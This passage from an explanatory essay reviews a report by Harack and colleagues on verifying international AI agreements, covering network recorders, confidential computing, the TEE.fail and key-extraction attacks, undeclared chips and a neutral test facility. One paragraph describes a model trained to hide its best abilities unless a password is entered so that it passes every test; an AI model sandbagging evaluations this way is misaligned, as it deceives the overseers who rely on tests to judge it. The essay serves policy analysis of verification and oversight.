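Harack and colleagues rate six examples of agreements, first as if states adopted them today and then after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
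| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept some risk that the receiver will misuse them. Pooling is easier because a joint institution normally gives members enough information to see how it uses their contributions.

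How soon verification could be deployed depends largely on where the equipment goes. Off-chip devices, such as network recorders, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Adding a new feature to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce the new chips and data centers would have to replace many of their old ones. Confidential computing avoids this delay on chips that already support it.

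Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could apply the whole scheme to a small number of important data centers in about a year. A more robust system covering more chips would probably take one to three years of intense effort.

These estimates look optimistic. According to the same report, the cost, difficulty and timing of using network recorders at scale are unresolved, and no civilian AI data center is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Fixing that weakness alone would take years. Arms control has also tended to move slowly. Engineers started developing ways to verify missiles years before the 1987 treaty, and the verification problem delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades.

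### Why weapons are harder

Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states are reluctant to let anyone inspect their weapons. Harack and colleagues consider several claims a state might try to prove about an AI-enabled weapon, and each has a serious drawback.

A state could show that the AI has no control over certain functions, such as firing. Inspectors would need to study the hardware, and the state could still have a remote automated system send the command to fire. That would at least limit the weapon by requiring it to stay in contact with its base. Alternatively, the state could show that the weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate fully on its own, but this too would reveal its design.

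Proving that a weapon contains an approved AI model is harder, because its owner can change the software after an inspection. Preventing this would take hardware that nobody is known to have built, and Harack and colleagues think several years of work might produce it.

The last option is to check how a state used the weapon. The weapon would keep a log, and a neutral facility would examine it, perhaps years later. Either a computer would have to judge whether an attack complied with humanitarian law, or people would have to read secret military records. Harack and colleagues chose weapons as the hardest case, so civilian devices might be easier to regulate.

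### Physical tampering

A government that controls a data center can take the servers apart. Harack and colleagues accept that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines any form of hardware governance. They also note that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

The TEE.fail attack, announced in October 2025, showed that this is a practical problem. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server TEEs. In some cases, these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers needed physical access, but their equipment was cheap. Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

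TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, because their protection relies on the CPU's TEE. With the stolen keys, an attacker can run AI programs on a GPU without protection and still pass attestation. This is one of the worst possible failures for an arms-control agreement, because a Prover could run a forbidden job while the Verifier received evidence of compliance.

Intel and AMD both published advisories but said their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek. Neither company plans a fix, SC Media reported. That may be acceptable to a business renting servers from a cloud provider it broadly trusts, but in the 2025 scheme the party under suspicion is the one with physical access.

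Academic designs often make the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a method for attesting properties of large generative models, which could help fill the gap left by an H100's attestation report. But it assumes the H100 hardware is trustworthy and excludes attackers who tamper with memory connections or swap GPUs. Harack and colleagues also cite *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by Aidan O'Gara and others. A key theme of that paper is the limited resistance of TEEs to sophisticated attacks.

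Since the chips cannot protect themselves, Harack and colleagues rely on guarding them with cameras, other sensors, tamper-evident enclosures and inspectors. This is a sensible answer to TEE.fail, because that attack requires physical access to the server. But NVIDIA alone shipped about 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, according to a study they cite, so inspecting every chip frequently is not feasible. AI chips also fail often, and an inspector might have to be present each time a technician replaced one. Nobody has measured how much this would slow a data center down.

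### Theft of keys by software

Cameras don't protect against an attacker who can steal a key without touching the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. The researchers used only software to extract the root secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys.

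AMD had tied those keys to the version of the processor's firmware, so that someone who broke into old firmware could not forge reports from a newer version. Anyone with the root secret can bypass this safeguard, so a machine's report that it has the latest firmware no longer proves that it does. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on the Milan generation, but a Verifier would have to consider that other processors might have similar flaws known only to a rival state.

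Harack and colleagues expect flaws of this kind. They advise treating any system as vulnerable unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years or decades, and they suggest large public rewards for anyone who finds a weakness. Their main defence is to run confidential computing and network records in parallel. If the Prover has a probability p₁ of defeating one system and p₂ of defeating the other, its probability of defeating both is

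p = p₁ × p₂.

In the example, p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 5%, so the Prover's overall chance of success is 1%. If the Prover already has the chips' keys and can defeat the first system every time, p₁ becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 5%. The second system still gives substantial protection if it works as well as hoped.

The formula holds only if the systems fail independently, but a Prover that got past the cameras could tamper with both. There are already attacks on TEEs, but the network recorders do not exist yet.

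The parallel systems also do not protect the neutral data center, where the scheme needs confidential computing however the Prover's data center produces its commitments. Stolen keys could therefore expose secrets or falsify results there, where both states' most sensitive data come together.

### Whether the chips match their design

A state also has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip it described, with no hidden functions. A full inspection destroys an advanced chip, so inspectors could take apart only a sample. There is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a back door in a chip outside the sample could go undetected.

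Inspectors could instead watch the chips being designed and made. But companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC guard their methods closely, and their governments would probably regard disclosure as a threat to national security.

This is another reason to use network devices with simpler chips, since engineers can reliably image an older chip with a single layer of circuits. But such devices don't make the neutral data center more trustworthy if its computers use advanced chips that neither state can inspect.

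NVIDIA's secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about its software. Gu and colleagues could study the open parts of the company's driver, but not the closed parts of CUDA, its system for running programs on GPUs. CUDA handles users' data and AI models, so the researchers had to infer how NVIDIA protects some of the most important transfers.

### Leaks of information

Even if the keys stay secret, a computer can reveal information through its power use, timing or patterns of activity. Gu and colleagues looked for such leaks by tracing six routes that data take between a CPU's TEE and an H100 GPU. Encryption protected most of the bulk data, but they found weaknesses on several routes:

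- **Management commands.** The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU, but most of the accompanying information is readable. Someone who controls the host machine could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- **Memory transfers.** Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size.
- **Erasing memory.** The driver signs its instructions to erase GPU memory, which prevents an attacker from altering them. But the signal that the job is finished has no protection, and an attacker could tamper with it.

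The researchers could not determine whether the CUDA route was secure. They tested only one GPU at a time because their machine did not support confidential computing across multiple GPUs. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the exposed information and disguising the timing differences.

These leaks are probably a minor concern in the Prover's own data center, since the Prover already knows what its machines are doing. They matter more in the neutral data center, which holds secrets from both sides. The weakness in erasing memory is especially relevant there, because the Prover needs proof that the facility has deleted its data.

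To limit leaks, Harack and colleagues suggest aggregating the sensor readings and placing groups of chips at least a few feet from other equipment. They add that any signal that could leak data could also help a Verifier notice tampering. They accept that some risk would remain, and states would have to weigh it against the value of the extra evidence.

### Undeclared chips

The scheme can account for the work of declared chips, but it cannot show that a state has no others. A Prover might keep an undeclared data center or manufacture chips in secret.

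The supply chain makes this difficult. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC dominates production of the chips themselves. States could keep a registry of chips and their owners, and compare a rival's declarations with satellite images, intelligence and information about its power grid. Large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a full map of a country's power grid would also help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing the two states' information inside a secure facility, but they think the idea needs more research.

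Their first assumption, that developers can spread training over many small sites, makes the problem worse, because a state would not need one huge hidden data center and small sites are harder to find. The most powerful consumer graphics cards are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and including them would add a very large number of devices to the agreement.

Harack and colleagues consider a perfect system that covers only 80% of the Prover's hardware. They say that how much this should worry a Verifier depends on the purpose of the agreement. The missing 20% might be tolerable under a rule meant to slow the growth of the largest models, but it would be much more serious under a ban on a dangerous model that a state could train with a small share of its chips.

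### The neutral data center and its tests

Both versions of the scheme need the neutral data center, which would be an obvious target for spies. Harack and colleagues call its feasibility a major crux for the future of AI verification. States could start building it immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and it is not yet clear that such a facility is possible. The "yes" in their table for data center regulation depends on solving these problems within five years.

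The facility would have a narrow purpose, so it could be small and disconnected from outside networks, which gives some grounds for hope. But both states would want to monitor it continuously, which requires some information to leave the building. How to combine this isolation with monitoring is an open question.

The tests inside the facility also have to work. A Prover could train a model to hide its best abilities unless a user enters a password, so that it looks harmless in every test. Examining the training code might expose the trick, but that code may be the Prover's most valuable secret. The Prover could refuse any test that might reveal too much, and the Verifier would not want to disclose exactly what it is looking for. Harack and colleagues do not know how a negotiation over the tests would end.

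Finally, the scheme depends on cryptography that future quantum computers might break. Harack and colleagues expect new "post-quantum" algorithms to replace the vulnerable ones at little cost. Until then, an attacker could store data encrypted with today's most common methods and decrypt it once such computers exist.

### The Oxford hardware lab

Some of the report's authors are now working on the missing hardware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts a new Hardware AI Governance Lab, which Amro Awad and Robert Trager co-direct. Ben Harack, the report's lead author, co-founded the lab and leads its research. A May 2026 copy of the lab's web page lists 16 members, not including Atamli.

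The lab's researchers want to turn governance ideas into chip designs and then into early prototypes. They are also studying how states that distrust each other could carry out an agreement without interrupting AI systems already in use. They planned to release a first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026, as a basis for later proof-of-concept systems. Even if they keep to that schedule, a device that two rival states could test would come much later.
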